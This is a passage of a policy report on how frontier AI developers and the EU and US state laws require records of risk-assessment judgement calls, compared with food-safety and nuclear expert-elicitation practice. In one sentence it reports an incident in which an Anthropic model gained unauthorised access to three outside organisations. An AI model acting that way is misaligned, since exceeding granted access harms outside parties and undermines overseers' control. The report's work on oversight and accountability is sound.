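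OpenAI wants the group to provide "a diversity of perspectives", so it evidently expects members to disagree at times, but it doesn't promise to record who disagreed or why. By contrast, the opinions of any outside experts the group consults become part of the analysis that the group considers.

Anthropic's internal feedback comes closest to a record of dissent. The company asks for it in order to find weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis, and sends it to the people who make the decision and then to the board and the Trust. An objection can therefore reach the directors even if the drafters and the chief executive reject it. Neither OpenAI nor Google describes an equivalent safeguard.

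Anthropic's feedback process still falls short of what an auditor would need. Anthropic sensibly allows its staff to use the feedback to improve the report, but it doesn't require them to keep the earlier draft. A director might then read an objection to a paragraph that is no longer there and be unable to tell whether the drafters fixed the problem or just deleted the text. Anthropic also doesn't require the drafters to answer objections. Because it asks for criticism of the report, it may not hear from a colleague who finds the analysis competent but would put the risk at five times the stated level.

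Anthropic has a stricter rule for reports that someone may have broken the policy. It must investigate each report, document it and the findings, and update the board every quarter. But an employee who thinks Anthropic should have called a risk "moderate" instead of "low" is not alleging a breach, so this rule would not normally produce a record of the disagreement.

The GovAI reviewer points out that Google's framework doesn't explain what happens when internal teams disagree. The three companies' published commitments compare as follows.

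| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named roles | Experts draft. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. | The Safety Advisory Group recommends. The chief executive or a designee decides. | The Launch Review forum approves releases, but the framework doesn't assign particular decisions. |
| Reasons | In the Risk Report | The group's reasoning, and a justification for accepting the remaining risk | A safety case if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level |
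| First and final views | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the risk-management process |
| Dissent | Internal feedback goes to the decision-makers, the board and the Trust. No separate record of dissent. | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evidence consulted | Evaluation results and, "as appropriate", other evidence | The reports that the advisory group receives | Types of evidence, with no stated duty to record what assessors consulted |

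A company marked "Not mentioned" may still keep the record. Anthropic kept its survey answers without a published rule requiring it. OpenAI calls its governance framework the public summary of the safety framework it maintains for the EU, so it has at least one fuller document that outsiders cannot read. Google may have detailed minutes from every Launch Review meeting. But a company that keeps records only by habit can stop without breaking a promise, and nobody outside would know.

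### Who can see the records

Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July, it promised to share the report with all staff with regular security clearance, but it decided that some information was both important to the assessment and too sensitive for such a large group. Other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. The policy guarantees the internal feedback only to the decision-makers, the board and the Trust, so most employees can check the conclusion against what they know but may not see their colleagues' objections.

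OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The summary doesn't have to include the group's reasoning. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from the leadership.

Outside access is much narrower. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about the model. The second has a reasonable safeguard, since the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that it holds.

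Whether a model has crossed the automated research threshold is one of the hardest judgement calls Anthropic makes, and it is where an outsider could help most. But if Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model hasn't crossed it, the company has no obligation to let anyone outside check. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review anyway, but somebody on the Trust has to suspect that a review is worthwhile.

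When a review does happen, the terms are fairly good. Reviewers must know how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead, have incentives to be candid, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They can publish anything except confidential information, which is an improvement on the veto METR accepted in the spring.

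External reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, after executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. It promises reviewers the report and some time for follow-up questions, but not earlier drafts, internal feedback or raw survey answers. METR saw an internal review in the spring only because Anthropic chose to share it.

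Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer, roughly once a year, to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could find that nobody had asked for internal feedback, but could not fault Anthropic for having no record of people's first estimates, because the policy doesn't require one. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek independent opinions for its advisory group, and Google says it involves external experts "as needed". Neither company promises to give these experts a record of how it reached its decision.

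### Why companies want discretion

Companies have some good reasons for avoiding rigid rules. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance. Fixed tests might miss a new danger or signal danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic now has to argue that the risk is low, using whatever evidence seems best at the time.

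Fixed procedures can also lower the quality of the work. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and the company found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It once finished its evaluations three days late because the teams were working on better elicitation. The company reported the delay as a departure from the policy and extended the interval to six months.

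OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, and its rules let the leadership act without the advisory group. In an emergency, it would be dangerous if the group could delay a model's withdrawal by failing to agree. But the leadership can also act without the group when there is no emergency, including to release a model.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone.

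Outsiders can no longer predict what a company will do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest version of this complaint in its title. OpenAI does promise not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, but that promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the model is High and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can even lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

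Discretion also makes it harder to compare companies. Anthropic says one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" and wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, and a reader would struggle to tell whether the companies had different evidence or different standards.

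Most arguments for discretion are about what a company decides, and they aren't reasons against recording how it decided. Anthropic can choose a new test every month and still record who chose it and why. The stronger objections are that keeping records takes time, and that people may be less frank if they expect a regulator or a court to read what they write. These are reasons to keep the records short and limit who can read them.

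The companies already accept that they should record and explain changes to their rules. In July Anthropic revised its automated research threshold so that a model would not cross it merely by keeping AI progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed dramatically. This makes the threshold harder to reach, and the policy's changelog records the change, its date and Anthropic's reasons. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with justifications, within 30 days. Neither company promises a similar log of the judgements it makes under those rules.

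## What does the law require developers to keep and hand over?

The law could require records that the companies' own frameworks don't promise. The EU has the most demanding rules. Developers that follow its Code of Practice have to give the AI Office written reasons for releasing a model and, if asked, evidence of their key decisions. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover what developers publish and which incidents they report. None of these rules expressly requires a developer to keep a record of what each person thought before a decision.

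### A voluntary code for a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms that come specifically from the most capable models. The rules cover a model by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three in the European Commission's Code of Practice, sets out one way to comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the chapter in July 2025.

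Developers must obey the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses those alternatives. The Code's statement of objectives, in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), warns that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore accept that a developer had kept every record in the Code and still find that it had broken the Act.

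### The reasons in the Model Report

Several of the measures relevant to judgement calls concern the Model Report, in which a signatory tells the AI Office about a model's risks. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead.

That description can contain very little detail. A developer could write that its experts drafted an assessment, an advisory group discussed it and the chief executive approved the release, without saying how much the group disagreed. The Code requires a signatory to explain whether and how the findings of independent evaluators informed its decision, but not what it did with an objection from its own staff.

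Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report the analysis behind their reasons. This includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they scored its answers. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to disclose that it counted refusals as successes, but not who chose that rule or when.

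The measure also covers uncertainties and assumptions, but only those about "how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems". OpenAI's hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated help fits that description, but an assessor's doubt about whether a test measures the right skill fits it less well. Such doubts can still appear in the description signatories must give of their safety margin, which has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment. One of the Code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can't know how accurate its past assessments were unless it recorded them in a form that later events could prove wrong.

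Many risk estimates do not take such a form. Measure 3.4 requires a signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but allows a single word such as "moderate". The Code is stricter about forecasts. In its safety framework, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Dates can turn out wrong, so these forecasts may become a better test of a company's judgement than its risk ratings.

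It isn't clear how the Code applies to a staff survey like Anthropic's. Its examples of model evaluations are mostly tests and experiments, such as benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people, and don't include staff surveys. But its definition of an evaluation is broad enough to cover one, and Measure 7.3 calls for the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". The AI Office could reasonably argue that this includes the first answers of five people who later changed their minds, though a developer could reply that only the final answers were results.

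The Model Report is useful mainly because of its timing. Signatories must give it to the AI Office by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but an interim version must already contain the reasons for proceeding. When a signatory updates the report, it must log what it changed, why and when, so it can't improve its reasons later without leaving a record. The regulator therefore has the official reasons by soon after the release, usually before anyone knows how the release will turn out, but it has no similar fixed record of the discussion that produced them.

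The deadline depends on a model reaching the market, so a developer may never have to write a Model Report for a model it uses only internally. Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company doesn't intend to release, could be an example.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to the provisions on public transparency and the weakening of those on risk assessment.

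### Who holds which responsibility

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the risk management is adequate. They must describe the allocation in their frameworks. A signatory can satisfy the measure by adopting an arrangement set out in the Code, under which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This separation should make it easier for that person to give unwelcome advice.

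The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because this part of the commitment most needed clarification. The report interprets the measure's wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist.

A clear allocation of responsibility would help a regulator find the right person to question. But a chart showing that a company has a chief risk officer doesn't show whether that officer took part in a particular decision or had read the disputed test results. Measure 8.2 comes a little closer, since signatories have to give the people responsible suitable "access to information and knowledge", but they don't have to record what those people read.

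### Key decisions, compiled on request

Measure 10.1 is the closest the Code comes to requiring an audit trail. Signatories must write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, their evaluations and their safety mitigations, keep these up to date, and retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. For a model released in September 2026, such as Astra, that means until at least September 2036.

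Signatories must also "keep track of" the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessments. If they rely on a particular method as best practice or state of the art, they have to keep track of why they chose it. Most of the important judgement calls would fall under these requirements. But signatories don't have to keep this information in one place, and may wait to compile it until the AI Office asks.

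The Code doesn't define a key decision, so a developer that chooses the 80th percentile as a pass mark could treat that choice as a key decision or as a technical detail. The ten-year rule comes before the passage on key decisions, which has no retention period of its own, so a developer could argue that it may discard these records sooner. When a developer updates a document, its earlier position is also lost unless someone saves the old version. The Code requires a log of changes for frameworks and Model Reports, but Measure 10.1 doesn't mention one.

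A record that a company compiles afterwards can show what people thought at the time if it draws on material from that time. Suppose the AI Office asked Anthropic in 2027 how it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its automated research threshold. With the original survey answers and the direct messages to the five employees, Anthropic could show who had first said "yes" and what it had asked them next, even though the answers and messages came from different systems. If Anthropic had kept only the final tally, it would have to ask 16 people to remember what they had believed a year earlier. By then they would know how the model had turned out, and some of them might have left the company.

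Even genuine documents can mislead when a company assembles them after the AI Office has begun investigating. The people who compile the file know which decision is being investigated, and they choose what is relevant. If the file contains no objections, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether nobody objected or the objections were in a chat that the company had since deleted.

The Code recognises this problem for serious incidents. A recital says developers can't document the relevant information "only in retrospect", because it is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so they should have processes for recording it beforehand. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to opinions, because somebody has to write down a person's first estimate, whereas a computer may automatically log what a model did.

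The Code's transparency chapter also requires signatories to protect their documentation from unauthorised changes, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Measure 10.1 has no equivalent safeguard for key decisions, though one would be useful.

A strict regulator could still read Measure 10.1 as requiring developers to note decisions when they happen, and as letting them delay only the compiling. That seems to be what keeping track of a decision means, and signatories also accept that they should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. On this reading, a developer that has to reconstruct a decision from memory has already failed to keep track of it. This seems the better reading, but a developer could dispute it, so it would help if the AI Office settled the point in guidance.

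### What the AI Office has asked for so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

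The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests within weeks, though accounts differ on the date and the number of companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number at more than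 30.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from 26 August, probably explains the numbers. It reports that questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, while questions about safety and security went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, did not name those developers. She said the Commission had left some developers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

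In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the office's requests. It added that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests may be the August ones or later ones. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

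In the safety requests, the office asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor use, and how they take account of outside safety recommendations. The question about recommendations comes closest to covering judgement calls, because a company can hardly explain why it rejected a recommendation without describing how it decided. The press accounts mention no request for the key decisions behind a capability threshold, so Measure 10.1 may not yet have been properly tested.

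If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

### Three state laws

The American laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Those summaries can cover a model that is never sold, for which the EU might never receive a Model Report.

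SB 53 has only a narrow rule on keeping records. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years, but not the drafts, votes or survey answers behind it. Developers still have a reason to keep that material, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A dated record of the reasoning would be a good way to prove good faith.

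New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed the following March brought it close to California's law.

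New York's law also lets a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Depending on how far that authority extends, the office might not need new legislation to specify which decisions developers must document.

Illinois goes furthest, because it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin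 a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Law firms describe this audit in different terms. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it an audit of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit. Latham & Watkins calls it a compliance audit, and Wilson Sonsini likewise says the auditors will assess whether developers comply. An auditor examining the model itself would ask whether it was dangerous, whereas a compliance auditor asks whether the company met its obligations. If nothing obliges a company to record individual estimates, a compliance auditor could give it a clean report without seeing any, as could the reviewer who checks Anthropic's compliance with its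 own policy.

### What none of the rules expressly asks for

The table lists what an auditor would want to know about a judgement call, the nearest legal requirement, and what a developer could still leave out. Most of these requirements are in the EU's Code.

| Item | Nearest requirement | What a developer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Responsibilities for risk, described in the framework (EU) | Who took part in a particular judgement |
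| First estimates | An estimate of each risk, in words or numbers (EU) | What each person thought before the discussion |
| What changed | Logs of changes to frameworks and Model Reports (EU), reasons for material changes to frameworks (California) | Changes of mind before the company settled on its conclusion |
| Who disagreed | How outside evaluators' findings informed the decision (EU) | Objections from staff, and the answers to them |
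| Evidence consulted | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks (EU) | Which results each person had seen before judging |
| When they judged | A Model Report by the time of release (EU) | When the company chose its pass marks and scoring rules |

These gaps are more in what developers must write down and keep than in what a regulator can demand. If a member of an advisory group emailed an objection to the chair, the AI Office could probably obtain the email. But if the member raised the objection aloud and nobody took notes, the developer could comply fully with a request for records and have no record of the objection to send.

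Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws are now similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states and everywhere else. Most American developers will therefore be free to omit whatever the three laws omit, unless the EU or a later law requires it.

### The case for leaving the details open

Lawmakers have reason not to fill in every row of that table, because the methods are still changing quickly. A law from early 2026 specifying exactly how to document a staff survey would have been of little use by April, when Anthropic was relying more on one officer's overall judgement. The Code's drafters describe risk assessment as "an evolving challenge" and want developers to get credit for finding other ways to achieve equal or better safety.

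Developers make many small choices in every assessment, and collecting everyone's first opinion on each would also leave less time for testing. The AI Office would then have to find the few important entries among many trivial ones. Under the Code, though, the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. Developers would also object if the EU and three American states each required a judgement record in a different format.

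But open wording also causes problems for developers, as Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act suggests. A company required to track its "key decisions" can't be sure how many decisions that covers. A cautious company may record far too much, while a careless one records almost nothing and believes it has complied. Open wording makes regulators' work harder too. GovAI finds that the current EU rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and a named response for each capability threshold.

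Requiring developers to keep only the dated originals of a few important judgements would take them little time and would not tie them to any one method. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. The Commission could use that review to define what counts as a key decision and to apply the ten-year rule to the original records.

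## How do food-safety and nuclear regulators require expert judgement to be recorded?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often need a number that nobody can measure in time, such as how hard an earthquake might shake a reactor. Both use forms of structured elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining experts' estimates, with their reasons and uncertainty. Since 1996, the NRC has expected a record of what each expert thought before a decision about nuclear waste, at least when an applicant relies on a formal panel of experts. EFSA has had detailed guidance on questioning experts since 2014. None of the rules for frontier AI expressly requires a record of what each assessor thought before a decision.

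These procedures are guidance, not law. EFSA wrote its guidance for its own staff, scientific panels and contractors. The NRC describes methods that its staff will accept, and applicants may use others if they can justify the result. But an applicant who skips steps can expect more questions, which is a reason to follow the guidance.

### How EFSA divides the work

EFSA assesses food risks for the EU, and the European Commission decides what to do about them. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers cases where the published evidence is missing, contradictory or of doubtful relevance. It starts from psychological research showing that people's unaided estimates are often biased, especially their estimates of how uncertain they are.

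The work has four phases. In the first, a working group defines the problem, models the risk and decides whether it needs experts. In the second, a steering group writes the questions, selects the experts and chooses a method. In the third, an elicitation group questions the experts. In their records, the working group explains why it needed experts, the steering group explains how it chose them, and the elicitation group reports the results and whether it followed the plan. The fourth phase combines these records in a technical report.

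Because one group hands its work to the next, the question is recorded before anyone answers it. If Anthropic had worked this way on its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, a dated document would have set out the threshold and the possible answers before the first employee replied. A reviewer could then have checked whether a "clarification" in the follow-up conversations matched what Anthropic originally meant.

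EFSA accepts that a risk model can contain too many uncertain quantities to put them all through the full procedure. It suggests a quick "minimal assessment" of every quantity, followed by a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the result changes when each quantity changes. Only the most influential quantities then go through the full procedure. The same approach would spare AI developers from fully documenting every small choice. OpenAI's rule for counting refusals would deserve a full record because it moved one of GPT-6 Astra's test scores across the pass mark, while many other scoring choices would not.

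### Questions, evidence and numbers

People construct probabilities when asked for them, so the wording of the question affects the answer. In one of EFSA's examples, an elicitor (the trained person who questions the experts) asks how likely it is that more than 10% of animals have a disease. An expert who had been fairly sure the figure was below 5% may now take 10% more seriously, even if the elicitor knows nothing about the disease. Offering an extra answer option can also lower the probabilities people give to the others. A record of the answers is therefore hard to interpret without the exact questions, as METR found with Anthropic's survey.

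People also give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, so EFSA wants experts to review all the relevant evidence first, so that they can recall all of it equally easily. Elicitors usually collect this evidence in a fixed dossier that every expert receives before judging. If two experts still disagree after reading the same dossier, they probably interpret the evidence differently, and a reviewer can ask why. Without a dossier, they may disagree only because one of them missed an important study.

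The choice of what goes into the dossier can also introduce bias. The NRC recommends a balanced set of material that covers the full range of views. Experts can ask for more, and everyone should then receive the additions. In an AI assessment, the developer would probably compile the dossier, so an outside reviewer would want to know what the developer left out, such as an early test that went badly.

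EFSA also explains why it prefers numbers to words, with an example about disease-carrying mosquitoes. Suppose a "small" share of them survives one spraying, and a "small" share of those survives a second. If "small" means 1% to 15%, the share that survives both could be as high as 15% of 15%, or 2.25%. Calling that combined share "very small" could therefore be wrong if "very small" means less than 1%.

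Single numbers can mislead too. If the best estimate for each spraying is 2%, multiplying the two gives 0.04%, which is below the 0.05% threshold for concern in EFSA's hypothetical example. But if the true share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 4%, and is the same for both sprayings, the average of its square is about 0.053%. Taking the uncertainty into account therefore puts the result above the threshold, even though the best estimate for each spraying is still 2%.

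The same arithmetic matters for OpenAI's hypothesis that an attacker would need a model's help over many steps. The steps are not independent, because someone who gets past the safeguards once has probably found a method that will work again. If they were independent, the attacker's overall chance of success would shrink quickly with each added step. An assessor who records only that each step is "unlikely" to succeed leaves the assumption of independence unrecorded.

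### The Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke procedures

EFSA describes three ways to get estimates from a group of experts. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and in how their answers are combined into one result.

In the Sheffield method, experts meet at a workshop after reading the evidence dossier and practising with probabilities. The elicitor first fills in a form that records who is present, what they know about the subject, their interests and the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, a median (the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below) and two quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The elicitor shows the group these answers, and the experts discuss why they differ, then agree on a single probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is.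 The elicitor plots the curve and checks that the experts accept what it implies. A complete record contains the private estimates, the main arguments and the agreed curve.

EFSA asks experts to agree on a final curve that represents what a neutral, intelligent observer could reasonably think after hearing all of them. It doesn't expect experts who begin far apart to end up believing the same thing. An expert can accept the curve as a fair summary and still privately expect a higher figure, so it would be a mistake to report the curve as everyone's personal view.

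In a Delphi exercise, the experts answer in writing and need not meet. The organisers choose how to run the survey, draft the questions, pilot them and send them to the panel. They collect the estimates and reasons, then return an anonymous summary to everyone. The experts can revise their answers in a second round, and sometimes in later ones, before the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. Because each round is written, the method records first and final estimates with little extra work. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, although a written exchange gives experts less chance to question one another closely.

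Cooke's method tests the experts with "seed" questions on the same subject, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. Each expert separately gives a low, middle and high value for each seed question and each real one. An analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges on the seed questions were accurate and informative, and checks how much the result depends on any one expert or question. The record should include the seed questions, since poorly chosen ones could reward the wrong kind of knowledge.

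The three methods also differ in how much they reveal about who gave which estimate. Participants in a Sheffield workshop usually know who said what. Delphi panellists see each other's estimates without names. Users of Cooke's method commonly publish the experts' names and estimates but let only reviewers see which expert gave which estimate.

EFSA publishes a report of the results and a technical document that lets the public review the process. It also gives each expert a confidential summary of their own input, so they can check that the elicitor understood them. EFSA keeps the underlying records itself, whereas an AI regulator would have to get such records from the developer.

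### EFSA's rules on uncertainty

EFSA went further in 2018 by making uncertainty analysis compulsory in all its scientific assessments. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains that assessors must document every source of uncertainty they identify. They should express the combined effect of as many of these as possible in numbers and describe the rest in words. EFSA's panels tried a draft of the rules for a year. Some people objected to quantifying uncertainty, often because it relies on expert judgement, but EFSA's Scientific Committee kept the rule.

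EFSA warns that words such as "low" are ambiguous and can also imply a value judgement that assessors have no authority to make. Someone who calls a risk "low" may mean that it is improbable or that it is acceptable. EFSA wants its assessors to describe the uncertainty and leave decision-makers to decide what to do about it. This concern applies directly to AI. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same executives may decide both how probable a risk is and whether to accept it, so a record that keeps the probability separate from the decision would be especially useful.

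Benford and colleagues also describe uncertainty as "personal and temporal". It belongs to particular assessors at a particular time, so there is no single true uncertainty to discover later. This is a strong reason to put names and dates on estimates. If an assessor gives a 5% chance in March that a model is over a threshold, and tests in May show that it is, the estimate may still have been reasonable in March.

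Some laws and officials call for a yes-or-no answer, just as an AI developer must decide whether a model is over a capability threshold. EFSA's solution is to agree on criteria for turning an uncertain judgement into a yes or no. A developer could state, for example, that it will treat a model as below a threshold only if its assessors are at least 95% sure that it is. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had no such criterion.

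EFSA scales the effort to the time available, which ranges from days for urgent requests to years for complex ones. Its methods include informal, "semi-formal" and formal elicitation. In the semi-formal version, the working group's own members can serve as the experts. This version keeps the defined question, shared evidence and written reasons of formal elicitation, but needs less organisation. It is probably the closest match to a developer's internal panel, though it lacks much of the independence of outside experts.

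### Nine steps for nuclear waste

The NRC's position in the 1990s resembled the AI Office's today. The US Department of Energy hoped to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada and would have to show the NRC that the site could contain it for thousands of years, which nobody could test directly. The department was seeking the licence and would also supply most of the evidence and the experts to interpret it.

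NRC staff had already criticised the department for using expert judgement where it should have used data and analysis. Other critics objected that it relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) explains how to run a formal elicitation and recommends that applicants consider one if data are not reasonably obtainable, if large uncertainties affect whether the site complies, if several theories fit the same data, or if someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough. All four situations occur in frontier AI assessments.

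The procedure involves three kinds of specialist. Generalists know how the project will use the answers, normative experts know about probability and the psychology of judgement, and subject-matter experts provide the estimates. There are nine steps, which an applicant can combine or adapt.

| Step | What happens | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the objective | The team decides what it needs to know | The precise question and how the team will use the answer |
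| 2. Select experts | The team looks for knowledge and a diversity of views | Selection criteria, names and possible conflicts of interest |
| 3. Break down the problem | Experts help split it into simpler questions | Definitions and assumptions |
| 4. Share the evidence | Everyone receives the same balanced material | The data, models and literature that experts used |
| 5. Train the experts | They practise giving probabilities and learn about biases | A description of the training |
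| 6. Obtain judgements | The team questions each expert, or team of experts, in private | Answers and reasons, in notes, a transcript or a recording |
| 7. Give feedback | Experts see their results and may revise them | The reasons for each revision |
| 8. Combine the judgements, if necessary | The team calculates or agrees on a joint result | Each individual opinion, the method and the effect of outlying views |
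| 9. Document the process | This continues throughout | What the team did, why, and who did it |

Kotra and colleagues encourage experts to change their minds when they have reason to, but want the team to document the reasons for any revision "scrupulously". They want experts to receive feedback soon after the session, and they see value in experts exchanging arguments. They warn the team against forcing a consensus, because the aim is a realistic picture of what the scientific community knows and doesn't know.

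When opinions remain far apart, the experts should comment on the opposing views. The applicant should then report each significantly different view, so that analysts can include it in the safety calculations or use it to see how much the result could change. The applicant must preserve each expert's opinion and give it to NRC staff, whatever method is used to combine the judgements. A "unanimous, consensus, or summary opinion" without this material will generally not be good enough for a licence.

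Anthropic's staff survey would not have met this standard, because Kotra and colleagues also want the team to question all experts in the same way. Under the NRC's approach, the regulator would have received each person's answer, so the miscounted one would have been hard to overlook, though the judgement about Opus 4.6 might not have been any better.

The NRC also asks for experts who are willing to be publicly named alongside their judgements. Naming them makes them accountable and lets readers check their qualifications. It could also make them cautious, or put off those who expect trouble from an employer. These problems may be worse in AI, where an expert who discusses biological weapons has reason to worry about unwanted attention. Giving the regulator the experts' names but publishing the estimates without them would keep most of the benefit.

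Kotra and colleagues state that an applicant who follows every step of the guidance still has to prove its case, and should not use elicitation to avoid collecting data that it could reasonably obtain. They therefore want the record to explain why the applicant used judgement instead of data. When a developer relies on its staff's impressions because a test has saturated, an AI regulator could likewise ask whether the developer had no time to build a harder test or did not try.

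### A climate forecast, from question to record

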